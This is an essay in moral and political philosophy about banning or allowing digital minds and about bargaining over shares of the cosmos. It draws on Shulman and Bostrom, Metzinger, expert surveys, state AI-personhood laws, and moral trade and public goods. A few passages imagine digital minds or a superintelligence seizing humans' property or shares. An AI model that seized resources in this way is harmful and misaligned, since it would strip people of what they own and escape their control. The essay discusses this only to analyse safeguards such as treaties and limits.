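According to Shulman and Bostrom, Nicholas Agar argued in 2010 that humans have a moral reason to oppose creating "posthumans" with greater moral status, power or capacity for well-being than ours, because humans might then owe them everything. This reason may apply only to humans. Avoiding a duty in this way is normal. For example, a couple may decide against a third child for the sake of the first two, even though they would have to feed the third once it was born.

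Shulman and Bostrom show how a basic income could produce the same result without utilitarianism. Suppose eight billion humans each need 1,000 units of income a year to survive, eight trillion digital minds each need one unit, and the government has 16 trillion units to hand out. Equal payments would give everyone about two units, and the humans would starve.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people more because they need more, and few people call that discrimination. In the example, payment by need would keep everyone alive and use the whole budget. But if the digital minds copied themselves until there were 80 trillion, it would take 88 trillion units. The reply works only if someone limits copying. Voting raises the same problem, since a huge digital majority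 with one vote each could rewrite the property laws that protect the human share.

Shulman and Bostrom think such limits could be fair. If people could pour garden debris into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, societies would surely restrict the practice. Prospective parents might have to post a bond or get a permit. If people could duplicate themselves, they might have to share their voting power with their copies. Such rules would apply to anyone who could reproduce so quickly, human or digital, and would address much of Agar's worry without a ban.

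Humans might also need to forbid digital minds in other galaxies if distance were not enough to keep humans safe. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to the resources of space could quickly dwarf one without it and leave it powerless in a conflict. They also warn that wars and seizures of property might happen as often as they have historically, but on the faster timescale of digital minds. If digital minds lived through 1,000 years in each calendar year, and seized other people's property once per century of their own time, a human who lived to 80 would face 800 seizures.

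They also suggest a remedy: AI systems could enforce permanent treaties, including ones that protect minorities. Two sides that distrust each other could build such an enforcer together. This might keep the human share safe for a very long time, but the prohibitionist could object to the enforcers themselves, because many would need at least human-level intelligence and might be digital minds.

### Does anyone lose by never existing?

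Another argument for a veto is that nobody would suffer from it. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict person-affecting view, which recognises duties only to people who exist, nobody wrongs a digital mind by failing to create it.

This answers one complaint about a veto but doesn't justify having one. The justification would have to come from harm to people who exist, and a veto would also frustrate the preferences of existing people who want to create digital minds.

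The strict view also does little to protect future humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a decision this large would change which people are later born. If humans in the year 2300 were poor because digital minds had taken most of the resources, those same people might never have been born without the decision to create digital minds, so on the strict view nobody would have wronged them.

Shulman and Bostrom say most people would reject the strict view, because it gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. The same critic thinks this conflates the claim that an act can be good only if it makes some particular person better off with the claim that creating happy people is neutral. The climate example counts against the first claim, but someone can reject that claim and keep the second. The critic seems to be right, since a person can want any future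 people to have a good climate and still think nothing is lost if no one is born.

Many people will be unsure whether creating happy lives is good. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who leans towards giving super-beneficiaries everything should still set aside some resources for existing humans, in case that view is wrong. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks creating happy minds is probably neutral has some reason not to forbid it in every galaxy forever.

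### Metzinger's moratorium and the fear of mass suffering

The fear that digital minds will suffer is a better reason for a ban, because almost every moral view counts suffering as bad. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He feared an explosion of suffering in machines that nobody understood well enough to help. A company that made one miserable mind by mistake could copy it a billion times. Metzinger wanted researchers to refine the moratorium as they learned more, so it might end early or continue past 2050.

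Concern about suffering can count against a ban. According to Shulman and Bostrom, some people who see no duty to create happy beings still think that the future as a whole should contain more good than bad. If terrible lives were going to exist anyway, these people might want enough happy digital minds to outweigh them.

Experts are fairly sympathetic to a temporary ban on creating digital minds. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad asked 67 of them in early 2025 whether a moratorium until 2040 would be good, leaving aside whether anyone could enforce it. The average answer was 5.1 on a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), and only 8 of the 65 who answered thought it would be bad. This support is notable because the sample probably overrepresented people who consider digital minds especially important, although those people may also worry most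 about mistreatment.

Supporters of a moratorium wanted time to understand consciousness, design happier minds and build institutions. They thought people would lose little by waiting, since they could still benefit from AI that isn't conscious. Opponents replied that computing power would accumulate during the pause. If the first digital minds arrived in 2041 instead of 2030, companies might be able to run vastly more of them at once, before anyone had learned from mistakes made on a small scale. A country that ignored the moratorium could also gain a lead, and research might continue in secret, with lower safety standards.

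The experts' forecasts suggest that timing matters. Their median estimates gave digital minds a 20% chance of existing by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 50% by 2050. They expected that within about five years of the first digital mind, such minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. They leaned only slightly towards expecting the minds' lives to be good on balance, and they thought the public would badly underestimate how much was at stake for the minds.

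For the impartialist, a moratorium is very different from a permanent veto. If it takes ten billion years to settle the reachable galaxies, a delay of 25 years is a few billionths of that time. He might gladly accept it to reduce the risk of filling those galaxies with misery. But he has to fear that the moratorium will become permanent, which some of the experts also listed as a risk. After forbidding digital minds for 25 years, a society may have lost interest in allowing them.

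### What a permanent ban would take away

Many people who value creating good new lives would regard a permanent ban on creating digital minds as what Shulman and Bostrom call an existential catastrophe, because it would drastically reduce the value of the future.

The argument is weaker against someone who doesn't share the impartialist's values, because the impartialist's wish to fill distant galaxies with minds is as external as her wish to keep them empty. But a ban would also frustrate some personal preferences. Bostrom and Shulman think that a faithful enough computer emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that a person could survive as an emulation much as people survive a coma. If they are right, a dying man who wants to continue this way is asking for something like medicine, and a ban would let him die because other people objected to the form in which he would live.

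Someone else may want to raise a digital child. The rules about bonds and permits show that reproductive liberty has limits, but a permit system still lets people have some children, whereas a ban would let them have no digital ones. This is a good argument against a total ban. It gives the impartialist very little support, though, because a right to have a few children doesn't include a right to fill a galaxy with them. A law allowing each person ten digital descendants would respect reproductive liberty about as well as current customs do, and would leave nearly all the galaxies without minds.

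A ban on digital minds might not deprive living people of the wealth that Shulman and Bostrom expect such minds to produce. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) recommend building AI from neural networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If unconscious machines could do the same work, the prohibitionist could have a generous share without any digital minds. This wouldn't satisfy the impartialist, who thinks a galaxy of unconscious machines is worth no more than a galaxy of bare rock unless somebody benefits from the machines' work.

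### The same mind in a different material

Shulman and Bostrom propose two principles to protect digital minds from unfair treatment, both taken from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. Under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, they also have the same status if they differ only in how they came to exist, for example if one was born and the other was built.

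These principles compare beings that exist, so they don't directly forbid a ban on creating digital minds, but they do rule out one simple argument for a ban. Someone who thinks it is fine to have a human child with a good life can't object to creating an equally happy digital child just because it is digital. She has to point to another difference, such as how quickly digital minds can be copied or the danger that nobody would notice the child's pain.

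The critic of Shulman and Bostrom notes that the substrate principle allows more discrimination than its name suggests. It applies only to beings with the same conscious experience, so someone who thinks consciousness requires biological neurons can accept it and still deny that any computer has interests. But that view would be a strange basis for a veto, because if no computer can be conscious, digital minds in the morally important sense are impossible, and a veto could only forbid machines that resemble them.

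Bostrom and Shulman allow for exceptions, because on some theories relationships affect moral status, so a pet matters more than a similar wild animal. They also distinguish equal status from equal treatment. If someone illegally made a million copies of himself, the law might limit the copies' political power to remove the incentive for copying, even though each copy mattered as much as anyone else. The principles can therefore accommodate many of Agar's concerns, including by allowing limits on copying and voting, but they don't allow treating digital minds as if they didn't matter.

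### Once the minds exist

A veto is much easier to defend before any digital minds exist than afterwards. Shulman and Bostrom observe that once the minds exist, the puzzles about people who might never live no longer apply. Under Dworkin's filter, we would count the minds' wishes for their own lives and discard the prohibitionist's wish that the minds didn't exist.

Once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian view would require humans to give them everything, and to die out if humans were no longer useful. Many other moral theories don't require people to hand over all their property to whoever would benefit most, but they also don't allow anyone to kill a harmless neighbour on the grounds that she should never have been born. Someone who opposed creating digital minds may reasonably drop the objection once they exist, just as an opponent of a dam may give up once a town has grown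 up around the lake.

She could still ask for a ban on making more digital minds, but if it covered copies, it could prevent existing digital minds from travelling or surviving accidents, a problem with no close human parallel. A digital mind might travel by sending a copy of itself to another computer and deleting the original, or recover from an accident by starting again from a saved copy. Bostrom and Shulman think a move between computers can count as survival.

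Designers could reduce the conflict by choosing what the minds want. Bostrom and Shulman would prefer minds whose wishes don't conflict strongly with those of the existing population. They also consider creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold human rights and property, which might give humans more security than any treaty. But they ask whether it would be wrong to engineer someone's consent so precisely. Parents teach their children to respect existing institutions, but many people would object if parents edited a child's genes for the same purpose.

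Engineered goodwill would partly address Agar's worry, because the minds wouldn't want to press their claims. It wouldn't satisfy a prohibitionist who thinks such minds shouldn't exist, and might make her more uneasy.

The first digital minds may arrive without anyone noticing. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* gave a median chance of 4.5% that digital minds would exist by the end of 2025. A legislature that later bans creating them may also have to decide what to do with those that already exist.

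### Protecting oneself or controlling others

Dworkin's filter would keep a veto that protects a person's own share and remove one that only expresses a view about how others should live. Whether the filter would keep the prohibitionist's veto depends partly on how dangerous digital minds would be to humans.

The self-protection argument for banning digital minds everywhere depends mainly on how much safety the ban adds to narrower rules. Suppose a person has a 5% chance of losing her share if people may create digital minds freely, 1.5% if there are strict limits on copying and no digital minds near humans, and 1% if there are none anywhere. The narrower rules provide most of the protection, and extending the ban to distant galaxies lowers her risk by only another half a percentage point.

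A difference in risk of half a percentage point may still be serious. Across eight billion people, it means an expected loss of 40 million shares, and Dworkin's filter gives no reason to ignore that loss. Anyone who would create trillions of happy minds at that risk to others has to explain why those others should bear it. But if better treaties or defences removed the difference in risk, the self-protective case for a ban everywhere would disappear, and whatever remained of her wish for one would be external.

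If she fears being overpowered, she has a reason to restrict powerful AI whether or not it is conscious, because an unconscious superintelligence could seize her share just as easily. Agar's worry applies only to beings with interests, because only they can have a just claim to her resources. Her wish to avoid such a claim is personal in Dworkin's sense, since it concerns what she will own. But it is a less sympathetic kind of self-protection, because she admits she would owe what she is trying to keep.

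Her fear that the minds would suffer isn't self-protection, though officials can still weigh that suffering directly. To find out which concern is behind her veto, someone could ask whether she would lift it if her share were perfectly safe and the minds were sure to be happy. If she still says no, the filter applies.

### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

American states have begun to pass laws about the legal status of AI, but these laws do not ban digital minds. Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* explains that these laws prevent government bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person. Tennessee followed in April 2026. According to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, Tennessee's law excludes AI, software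 and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code.

Other proposals have made less progress. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it stalled in the Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, had said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". In Kentucky, a state representative announced a bill in September that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026). A bill in Washington State would deny legal status to weather and astronomical objects as well as AI, which would prevent preservationists from making a galaxy a legal person.

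Delaware may instead let AI agents serve as the legally recognised managers of a new type of company, under state supervision. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes a draft law that would do this, but nobody had introduced it in the legislature by mid-November. Hoel and Aguirre fear that companies run only by machines would lead step by step to rights that leave humans powerless.

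None of the four laws forbids anyone to make a digital mind. Hoel and Aguirre explain that legal personhood is separate from consciousness. A corporation, for example, has some of a person's legal rights but no experiences. If a company in Utah built a conscious computer, the computer would have experiences but no legal personhood. Such laws still allow a cosmos full of digital minds, so they don't obstruct the impartialist or achieve the prohibitionist's aim.

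Laws that deny AI legal personhood reduce the danger that Agar described, because minds without legal standing can't vote, own galaxies or claim a basic income. But they may make mass suffering more likely. Animals aren't legal persons either, yet cruelty laws protect many of them because lawmakers accept that they can suffer. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would remove that basis for protecting AI by declaring it nonsentient, as well as denying it personhood. Meeker (2025) notes in *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement* that the declaration would hold "for all purposes" under Ohio law. The bill would also impose duties on developers and manufacturers, which implies that they will go on building AI. It was still in a House committee in April 2026.

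People who fear suffering should therefore be wary of laws that deny digital minds legal standing without restricting their creation. If many such minds were created under these laws, their owners could do almost anything to them. Hoel and Aguirre oppose personhood, but they avoid this combination by also recommending machines that are unlikely to be conscious.

The public may want some protection for digital minds. The median forecast in *Futures with Digital Minds* was that, ten years after the first digital mind is created, half of citizens would favour basic protection from harm. The median forecast for civil rights such as self-ownership was 30% support, and only a tenth of the experts expected a majority to be in favour. If these forecasts are right, laws against AI personhood could remain popular even as declaring that AI can't feel anything became very controversial.

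### What a majority could forbid

As far as these laws show, no American state has tried to ban digital minds outright, but about two-thirds of Americans in one survey supported a ban on developing sentient AI. If people voted on the future of the galaxies, supporters of such a ban might win. Forethought's Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that under majority rule, most people could ban activities or goods that they don't especially value but that minorities value highly, and so close off the most valuable futures.

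Suppose that, of 100 voters, 66 would each gain one unit from a ban, 10 would each lose 50, and the rest don't care. The ban wins easily, although its opponents lose 500 units and its supporters gain only 66. A simple vote records which outcome people prefer, but not how much they care.

A majority may still forbid some things that a minority wants. It may ban dogfighting, for example, even if a few people love it, because the dogs suffer. If digital minds would be miserable, a ban on creating them would be similar. If they would live well and threaten nobody, a ban would be more like forbidding a minority's religion because most people see no point in it. The strength of voters' feelings doesn't settle which comparison is right, and experts disagree about how well the minds would live.

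A rule that gave each person a veto would be even worse for the impartialist. If only one in a million of the eight billion people alive insisted on a ban, he would have to persuade all 8,000 of them. He could also veto a decision to leave the galaxies empty, but this wouldn't help him, because the galaxies stay empty as long as every plan to use them is blocked.

The Regulatory Review suggests that laws denying AI personhood should expire after, say, ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific finding should force a review. The same could apply to a ban on creating digital minds. An expiry date would suit such a ban because people who postpone creating digital minds can still create them later, but they can't undo the creation without ending lives. The date would protect the minority only if renewal were harder than a simple majority vote, since otherwise the same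 two-thirds could renew the ban every ten years.

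## Bargaining over how others use their shares

If living people each own part of the cosmos and can make agreements, a woman who hates hedonium can offer her neighbour some of her stars in return for not making any, and he can accept or refuse. A vote on what may happen in distant galaxies doesn't establish what the losers would accept in exchange. Bargaining could give objectors some influence over how others use their shares without a filter, a count of preferences or a judge of moral arguments. But when an owner cares what her neighbours do, they can also demand something from her before they agree to change their plans.

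### One batch of hedonium and two owners

Ownership without bargaining can produce an outcome that nobody wants. Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that even very limited individual rights can conflict with the Pareto principle. His example, as Chang recounts it, involves a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man wants to read it, but would enjoy the prude's discomfort at reading it even more.

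The same thing can happen to two galaxy owners, Ann and Bob, who have the means to make a single batch of hedonium. Ann thinks hedonium is a waste. If somebody has to make it, she would rather keep it in her own galaxy, where she can stop anyone from adding more. Bob wants it to exist, but he would like Ann to give up the space for it so that he can use his own galaxy for something else. From best to worst, they rank the outcomes as follows:

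- **Ann:** nowhere, in her own galaxy, in Bob's.
- **Bob:** in Ann's galaxy, in his own, nowhere.

Suppose each of them has the final say over their own galaxy.

1. "Nowhere" and "in Ann's galaxy" differ only in what happens in Ann's galaxy, so her ranking settles the matter, and "nowhere" is better.
2. "Nowhere" and "in Bob's galaxy" differ only in what happens in Bob's, so his ranking settles it, and "in Bob's galaxy" is better.
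3. Both of them prefer "in Ann's galaxy" to "in Bob's galaxy", so by the Pareto principle it is better.

These three judgements form a cycle. Hedonium in Bob's galaxy is better than no hedonium, no hedonium is better than hedonium in Ann's galaxy, and hedonium in Ann's galaxy is better than hedonium in Bob's, so whichever outcome they choose, another is better. If they simply use their rights, the hedonium ends up in Bob's galaxy, although both would rather have it in Ann's.

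This can happen even if neither of them is malicious. Dworkin's filter doesn't help, because if officials count only what each wants for their own galaxy, they will also put the hedonium in Bob's galaxy. Sen thought such cases showed that people should not apply the Pareto principle everywhere. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom Chang quotes, would have people exercise their rights first and let society choose among the options that remain.

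### May owners trade their rights away?

Chang defends a different solution, which he credits to the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Ann and Bob each have a right to decide about their own galaxy, but they may give it up by agreement. They could sign a contract under which she keeps the hedonium in her galaxy and he makes none in his. Both prefer this to having no contract, and nobody has overruled either of them. Chang cites Brian Barry's view that a liberal right protects people against unwanted interference but doesn't stop them from trading it.

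Sen objected that under this solution, nosy wishes override personal rights whenever the two conflict. Chang answers that each person's nosy wish overrides only that person's wish for themselves. Ann accepts hedonium in her own galaxy because she cares even more about keeping it out of Bob's, and a liberal who respects her priorities should let her.

Sen also doubted that anyone could enforce such a contract. The lewd man can hand over the book, but he can't make sure the prude reads it. Distance makes this problem worse for galaxy owners, because news that Ann had broken the agreement could take millions of years to reach Bob. Chang regards enforcement as a practical obstacle and still considers the trade desirable in principle. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that superintelligence could make contracts impossible to break and very easy to arrange.

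Third, Bob might refuse the contract because he believes that people should run their own galaxies and leave others to run theirs. Sen thought this would not remove the conflict, since both parties might have been happier with the contract. Chang replies that if Bob would rather do without that happiness, they don't both prefer the contract, and nobody should press a benefit on him that he has turned down. Sen and Chang disagree about whether someone's preference is what would make him happier or what he would choose. But they are closer on the main point, because Sen later accepted that people should generally be free to exchange rights of this kind. Sen (1996), in *Rights*, also connects the paradox to how people form their preferences when their lives affect one another.

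With eight billion owners, unanimity will be rare, because it fails if even one person thinks owners should mind their own business and wants that view to count. Chang points out that Ann and Bob may still trade unless someone has given the objector a veto. The objection means only that the Pareto principle no longer requires the trade.

People could also avoid most of these conflicts by choosing carefully which decisions to protect. According to *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996), even rights that everyone accepts in a constitution can lead to a similar paradox, but such cases should be unlikely and do little harm if its writers choose well which actions to protect. A right to run one's own galaxy looks like a good choice if each owner cares much more about how it is used than everyone else combined, which depends on how many other people there are.

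### What Ann could offer Bob

Ann would still like there to be no hedonium at all, and she could achieve this by offering Bob something he wants more. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. She agrees to give 1% of hers to the same cause if he stops eating meat. Both make a small sacrifice and think the world is better for it.

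Ord calls a trade pure if both people think the result is morally better. If Ann gives Bob stars for his own enjoyment in return for his not making hedonium, the trade is mixed, because Bob may think the world is worse without hedonium and still accept.

People can make a pure trade even when they hold opposite views on an issue. In Ord's example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so both would rather send the combined $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both admire.

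Ann might likewise plan to spend 1,000 stars on a campaign against hedonium, and Bob 1,000 stars on a campaign for it. If each believes their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's, each thinks the other's campaign will cancel half of theirs. The two campaigns together are then worth only as much to each of them as 500 stars spent on their own campaign unopposed. If both like the idea of a home for digital musicians, they should call off the campaigns and spend all 2,000 stars on it, as long as each values a star spent there more than a quarter of a star spent on their own campaign.

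Sometimes no single plan is better for both people than each going their own way. Ord suggests that they could then toss a coin to decide whose plan to follow, or that the person who gets their way could donate to the other's favourite cause. Payments usually work better, because people can adjust the amount until both gain.

Strangers have tried trades like these. Before the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites let thousands of voters offer to swap votes with people in other states, so that each vote went where it would help most. In 2012 another site planned to take equal donations meant for the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before anyone could make a trade, presumably because of unresolved legal questions.

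Ord thinks the greatest practical obstacle is trust. Ann has to know that Bob hasn't made any hedonium, which an inspector might be able to check. She also has to know that he would have made some if she hadn't paid him, which can't be inspected and which Bob himself may not know.

Even with perfect trust, two people who both want resources without limit can't gain very much from a hybrid good. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (February 2026) points out that a design almost perfect by both standards, used in both galaxies, would only double what each person gets. A hundredfold gain from a hybrid good would require a design almost perfect by a hundred different standards at once, and there probably isn't one.

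### A million owners who share one small wish

Much larger gains are possible if many people share a wish, even a weak one. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, and that satisfies all of them no matter who pays for it. For example, the economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1962 that poverty distressed him, and that he benefited equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid for it.

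Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill her galaxy with simulated copies of herself, which only she values, or with a shared good that everyone values a little, such as a civilisation of happy people. She values a galaxy of her own copies 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. The table shows how much one owner values different outcomes, counting a galaxy of the shared good as 1.

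| What the owner does | What everyone else does | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Makes copies | Make copies | 1,000 |
| Makes the shared good | Make the shared good | 1,000,000 |
| Makes copies | Make the shared good | 1,000,999 |
| Makes the shared good | Make copies | 1 |

If all the owners switch from copies to the shared good, each gets 1,000 times as much of what she wants. In general, if there are N owners and each values her own project r times as much as the shared good, switching multiplies the value to each by N/r, so they should all switch if N is larger than r. If only 500 people owned all the galaxies and r were still 1,000, they would do better to stay with their copies.

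This is encouraging for impartialists, who would lose their separate pool of resources if everyone owned an equal part of the cosmos. It could be enough for most owners to care slightly about the same thing and have some way of acting together, so impartialists might not have to persuade anyone to care as much as they do.

Forethought also works through a version with satiable wants, in which ten billion people share $100 trillion equally. A person's satisfaction fits this formula:

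Satisfaction = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

Here x is what she spends on basics such as food, shelter and luxuries, y is what she spends on copies of herself, and g is everyone's total spending on the shared good. If people act alone, each spends $400 of her $10,000 on basics and the other $9,600 on copies. Her satisfaction is then 20 + 240 = 260.

If everyone acts together, each dollar she spends on the shared good is matched by a dollar from everyone else. Together these buy $10 billion of the shared good and add 0.05 to her satisfaction, twice what a dollar of copies adds. Each person now spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on the shared good, which raises her satisfaction to 10 + 495, or 505. This is only about twice as high as before, because a dollar of copies adds as much to her satisfaction as $5 billion of the shared good, and there are 10 billion people.

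The shared good could be something an impartialist wouldn't like. Preservationists, for example, could pool their resources to keep galaxies wild. Forethought mentions huge nature reserves as something a coalition might fund and gives them a value of zero, below personal consumption. People may also prefer a smaller group whose goal is closer to their own ideal. Someone who values a wild galaxy 100 times as much as a galaxy of happy strangers will do better cooperating with a billion fellow preservationists than joining an agreement among all ten billion people. Forethought makes the same point about a nationalist who could cooperate with a billion compatriots.

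### Small objections multiply too

Many small objections can also outweigh an owner's large gain. Suppose each of the million owners gains 1,000 from her favourite use of her own galaxy, and every other owner loses 1 because they object to it. The losses from the use of a single galaxy then total 999,999, about 1,000 times its owner's gain.

If all the owners go ahead, each gains 1,000 from her own galaxy and loses 999,999 because of everyone else's, so they would all be better off leaving every galaxy empty. But each still has a reason to go ahead whatever the others do, because she gains 1,000 from her own galaxy and the losses it causes fall on other people. A million people now face the same problem as Ann and Bob, even though each cares little about any one neighbour's galaxy.

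With a million owners, objections to how one owner uses her galaxy outweigh her gain once each of the others minds by slightly more than a millionth of that gain. With eight billion owners, the threshold is about an eight-billionth. So writers of a constitution can't assume that an owner's interest in her galaxy outweighs everyone else's just because each neighbour cares only a little.

An owner shouldn't necessarily lose her galaxy because others dislike her plans for it. Suppose only one owner wants to do something the others dislike. They would have to offer her more than 1,000 units not to do it, or only about a thousandth of a unit each. If she accepts, both sides gain. A welfarist who adds up preferences may take a galaxy from an unpopular minority without compensation, but people bargaining under secure rights have to make an offer the minority will accept.

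Both the gain from the shared good and the loss from objections depend on value being linear, so that a million galaxies matter a million times as much as one, and on simply adding the effects of separate galaxies. When everybody is both an owner and an objector, each person can compare her own gain with her own loss. But adding up a million people's objections to one owner requires a common scale for different people's feelings, although bargaining does not.

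Scope insensitivity would change the results considerably, though the evidence for it is mixed. For example, an owner's interest in other galaxies might stop growing once ten are involved, so that it is never worth more than 10 to her.

- **A shared good:** The million owners need only ten galaxies of it between them. Each gives up a hundred-thousandth of her galaxy, which costs her 0.01, and gains 10.
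- **A shared objection:** Removing it completely would require every owner to give up a use worth 1,000 to save herself a loss of 10. They will all put up with it instead.

Some people don't respond to such bargains. Forethought observes that people rarely give away much more of their income when they learn that a charity is far more effective than they thought. People who want to spend a fixed share of their resources on moral causes won't contribute more stars even if an agreement makes each star do a million times more good.

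### Leaving the others to pay

An owner does best in the third row of the table, where she makes copies while everyone else makes the shared good. She gets 999 more than if she had joined in. This is free riding, and if everyone tries it, each gets 1,000 instead of a million.

People could try an assurance contract, in which each promises to pay only if enough others sign. If the contract requires everyone to sign, one refusal voids it, and in a population of millions somebody will refuse out of spite, error or principle. If it requires only 90%, each person may hope that the others will reach 90% without her.

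Forethought calculates the chance that a contract to fund a shared good would succeed. In one case, 1,000 people each value a dollar spent on the good 1% as much as a dollar spent on themselves. If 900 people signed, each would get $9 worth of value for $1, but the contract has only about a 33% chance of success. With 100 million people who value the good at 0.1%, the chance is 99%. If they value it at 0.001%, the chance falls to 0.001%, although a successful contract would give each person $900 worth of value for $1.

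Other voluntary schemes have similar weaknesses. An organiser could pay signatories a small reward if the contract fails, but people would still be tempted to let a successful contract go ahead without them. Matching people's donations requires outside money. Forethought cites a 2010 proof by Saijo and Yamato that certain one-round schemes cannot guarantee that everyone will choose to contribute. Schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who paid earlier, may do better.

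Future technology might make free riding easier. If people can edit their own values, an owner who expects to be asked to contribute could stop caring about the shared good. The organiser would then leave her out of the deal, and the others would provide the good without her help. The organiser could announce in advance that the deal must include everyone who ever cared, but owners who changed their values before the announcement would still avoid contributing.

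Forethought therefore prefers governments that can tax people to pay for widely shared goods. A tax solves the free-rider problem, but it again lets the majority decide what everyone else pays for. If most voters want hedonium, people who object to it will have to help pay for it, and if most want wild galaxies, impartialists will have to help pay for those. Under a voluntary contract, neither group would have to contribute to something they hate.

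Another proposal, evidential cooperation in large worlds, needs neither taxes nor contracts. A person treats her own choice as evidence about what similar decision-makers elsewhere in a vast universe will choose. If she makes the shared good, she expects many of them to make it too, and likewise if she free-rides. This removes the temptation to free-ride for anyone who reasons this way, but many people don't, and nobody knows how closely distant strangers' choices resemble ours.

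One useful effect of free riding is that it protects an unpopular owner from pressure to sell, because it is hard to collect a thousandth of a unit from each of a million objectors.

### Wants and objections that people adopt for money

People will misstate what they want if they can profit from it, and how they misstate it depends on the rules about who may do what. Suppose an owner would gain 1,000 from a project that each of her 100 neighbours would need 5 in compensation to accept. If she needs their permission, she can pay each of them 6 and still gain 400. But if each neighbour claims to need 15, she would have to pay at least 1,500, so she gives up a project that could have left all of them better off.

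If a galaxy owner may go ahead with a project without her neighbours' permission, they have to pay her to stop. Each neighbour will then play down their objections so that the others pay more, and she will exaggerate how much the project means to her. She may even invent a project so that they pay her to drop it. Ord describes someone who thinks animals don't matter and starts eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. A galaxy owner could draw up plans for hedonium in the same hope.

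Ord doubts this would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they saw the offers did more harm than good. This check works best for trades that people repeat every year. But the galaxies may be divided only once, and owners could have decades to develop expensive plans before anyone offers to buy them off.

Buyers could protect themselves by compensating others only for changing plans that existed before anyone expected compensation. They could also be sceptical of an objector who calls hedonium unbearable but wouldn't give up even one star to prevent it.

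### Threats to do what others hate

An owner who would never otherwise make hedonium might threaten to fill a galaxy with it unless Ann hands over some of her stars. An ordinary trade leaves both people better off than if they had never met, but a threat leaves its target worse off, whether or not she gives in. Forethought gives the example of a person with no interest in animals who threatens to mistreat them unless someone who cares about them hands over resources.

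External preferences make these threats possible. A woman who cares only about her own share loses nothing if a stranger fills a remote galaxy with hedonium, so the stranger can't blackmail her by threatening to do so. The more someone cares about how the rest of the cosmos is used, the more of it others can use to threaten them. Forethought warns that when many people cooperate on what they all value, it may also become easier to threaten them with something they all hate.

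Threats do the most damage when people carry them out. Suppose a galaxy of misery is as bad as 100 good galaxies are good. Using just 1% of galaxies to carry out threats would then more than cancel the value of all the others. Even if nobody carried out a threat, decent people might lose most of their resources to less scrupulous people, because decent people would give in to threats and not make any themselves.

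A court could refuse to enforce any agreement that someone obtained by a threat. But it would have to distinguish a person who sincerely wants hedonium from one who wants it only because someone else hates it, and both will claim to be sincere. It would be easier to forbid the worst uses outright, such as creating minds that suffer terribly, because the court wouldn't need to determine anyone's motives. Forethought isn't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

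### Is it fair to buy galaxies cheaply?

If the cosmos were divided equally, an impartialist could offer someone a lovely planet near home in exchange for everything she owns beyond the Milky Way. She might accept gladly, but that would leave open whether the trade was fair to her.

A defender of the purchase can say that the seller knows what she wants, that both parties gain by their own standards, and that it would be patronising to forbid the sale because somebody else thinks she ought to value large numbers more. There may also be a legitimate reason for a discount, since aliens may already have settled the most distant galaxies. Forethought expects people whose wants are satiable to prefer safe resources nearby and to trade away most of the rest.

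A critic might compare the buyer to a man who knows a drought is coming and buys a village's wells without telling the villagers. The comparison fits if the seller doesn't understand what she owns or what it will be worth. It fits less well if she understands both and still isn't interested, because the villagers would have kept their wells if they had known about the drought. Many people misread very large numbers, so buyers shouldn't assume that a low price reflects a seller's considered values. They could explain the offer in several ways and let her change her mind later.

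She may also have no use for distant galaxies herself but care a lot about what a buyer does with them. If he plans to fill them with hedonium, he should tell her before she signs. She could then refuse, ask for more, or sell on condition that nobody ever makes hedonium there.

Even well-informed sellers may accept too little for their shares because each of them sells alone. Suppose eight billion people would each lose 50 units if hedonium filled the whole cosmos, and proportionally less if it filled only part. One person's sale causes an eight-billionth of that loss, so she loses almost nothing by selling for a payment worth 1 unit. If everybody sells, each gains 1 and loses 50, even though all of them are sensitive to scope. None of them can protect the cosmos by holding out alone, but they could avoid the loss by bargaining as a group.

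Another worry is that sellers' descendants may come to care about the stars and feel cheated. Long leases would be fairer to them than permanent sales, and so would keeping part of each share for later generations. But a lease is of little use if the tenant changes the galaxy irreversibly, or if ending the lease would mean evicting billions of people.

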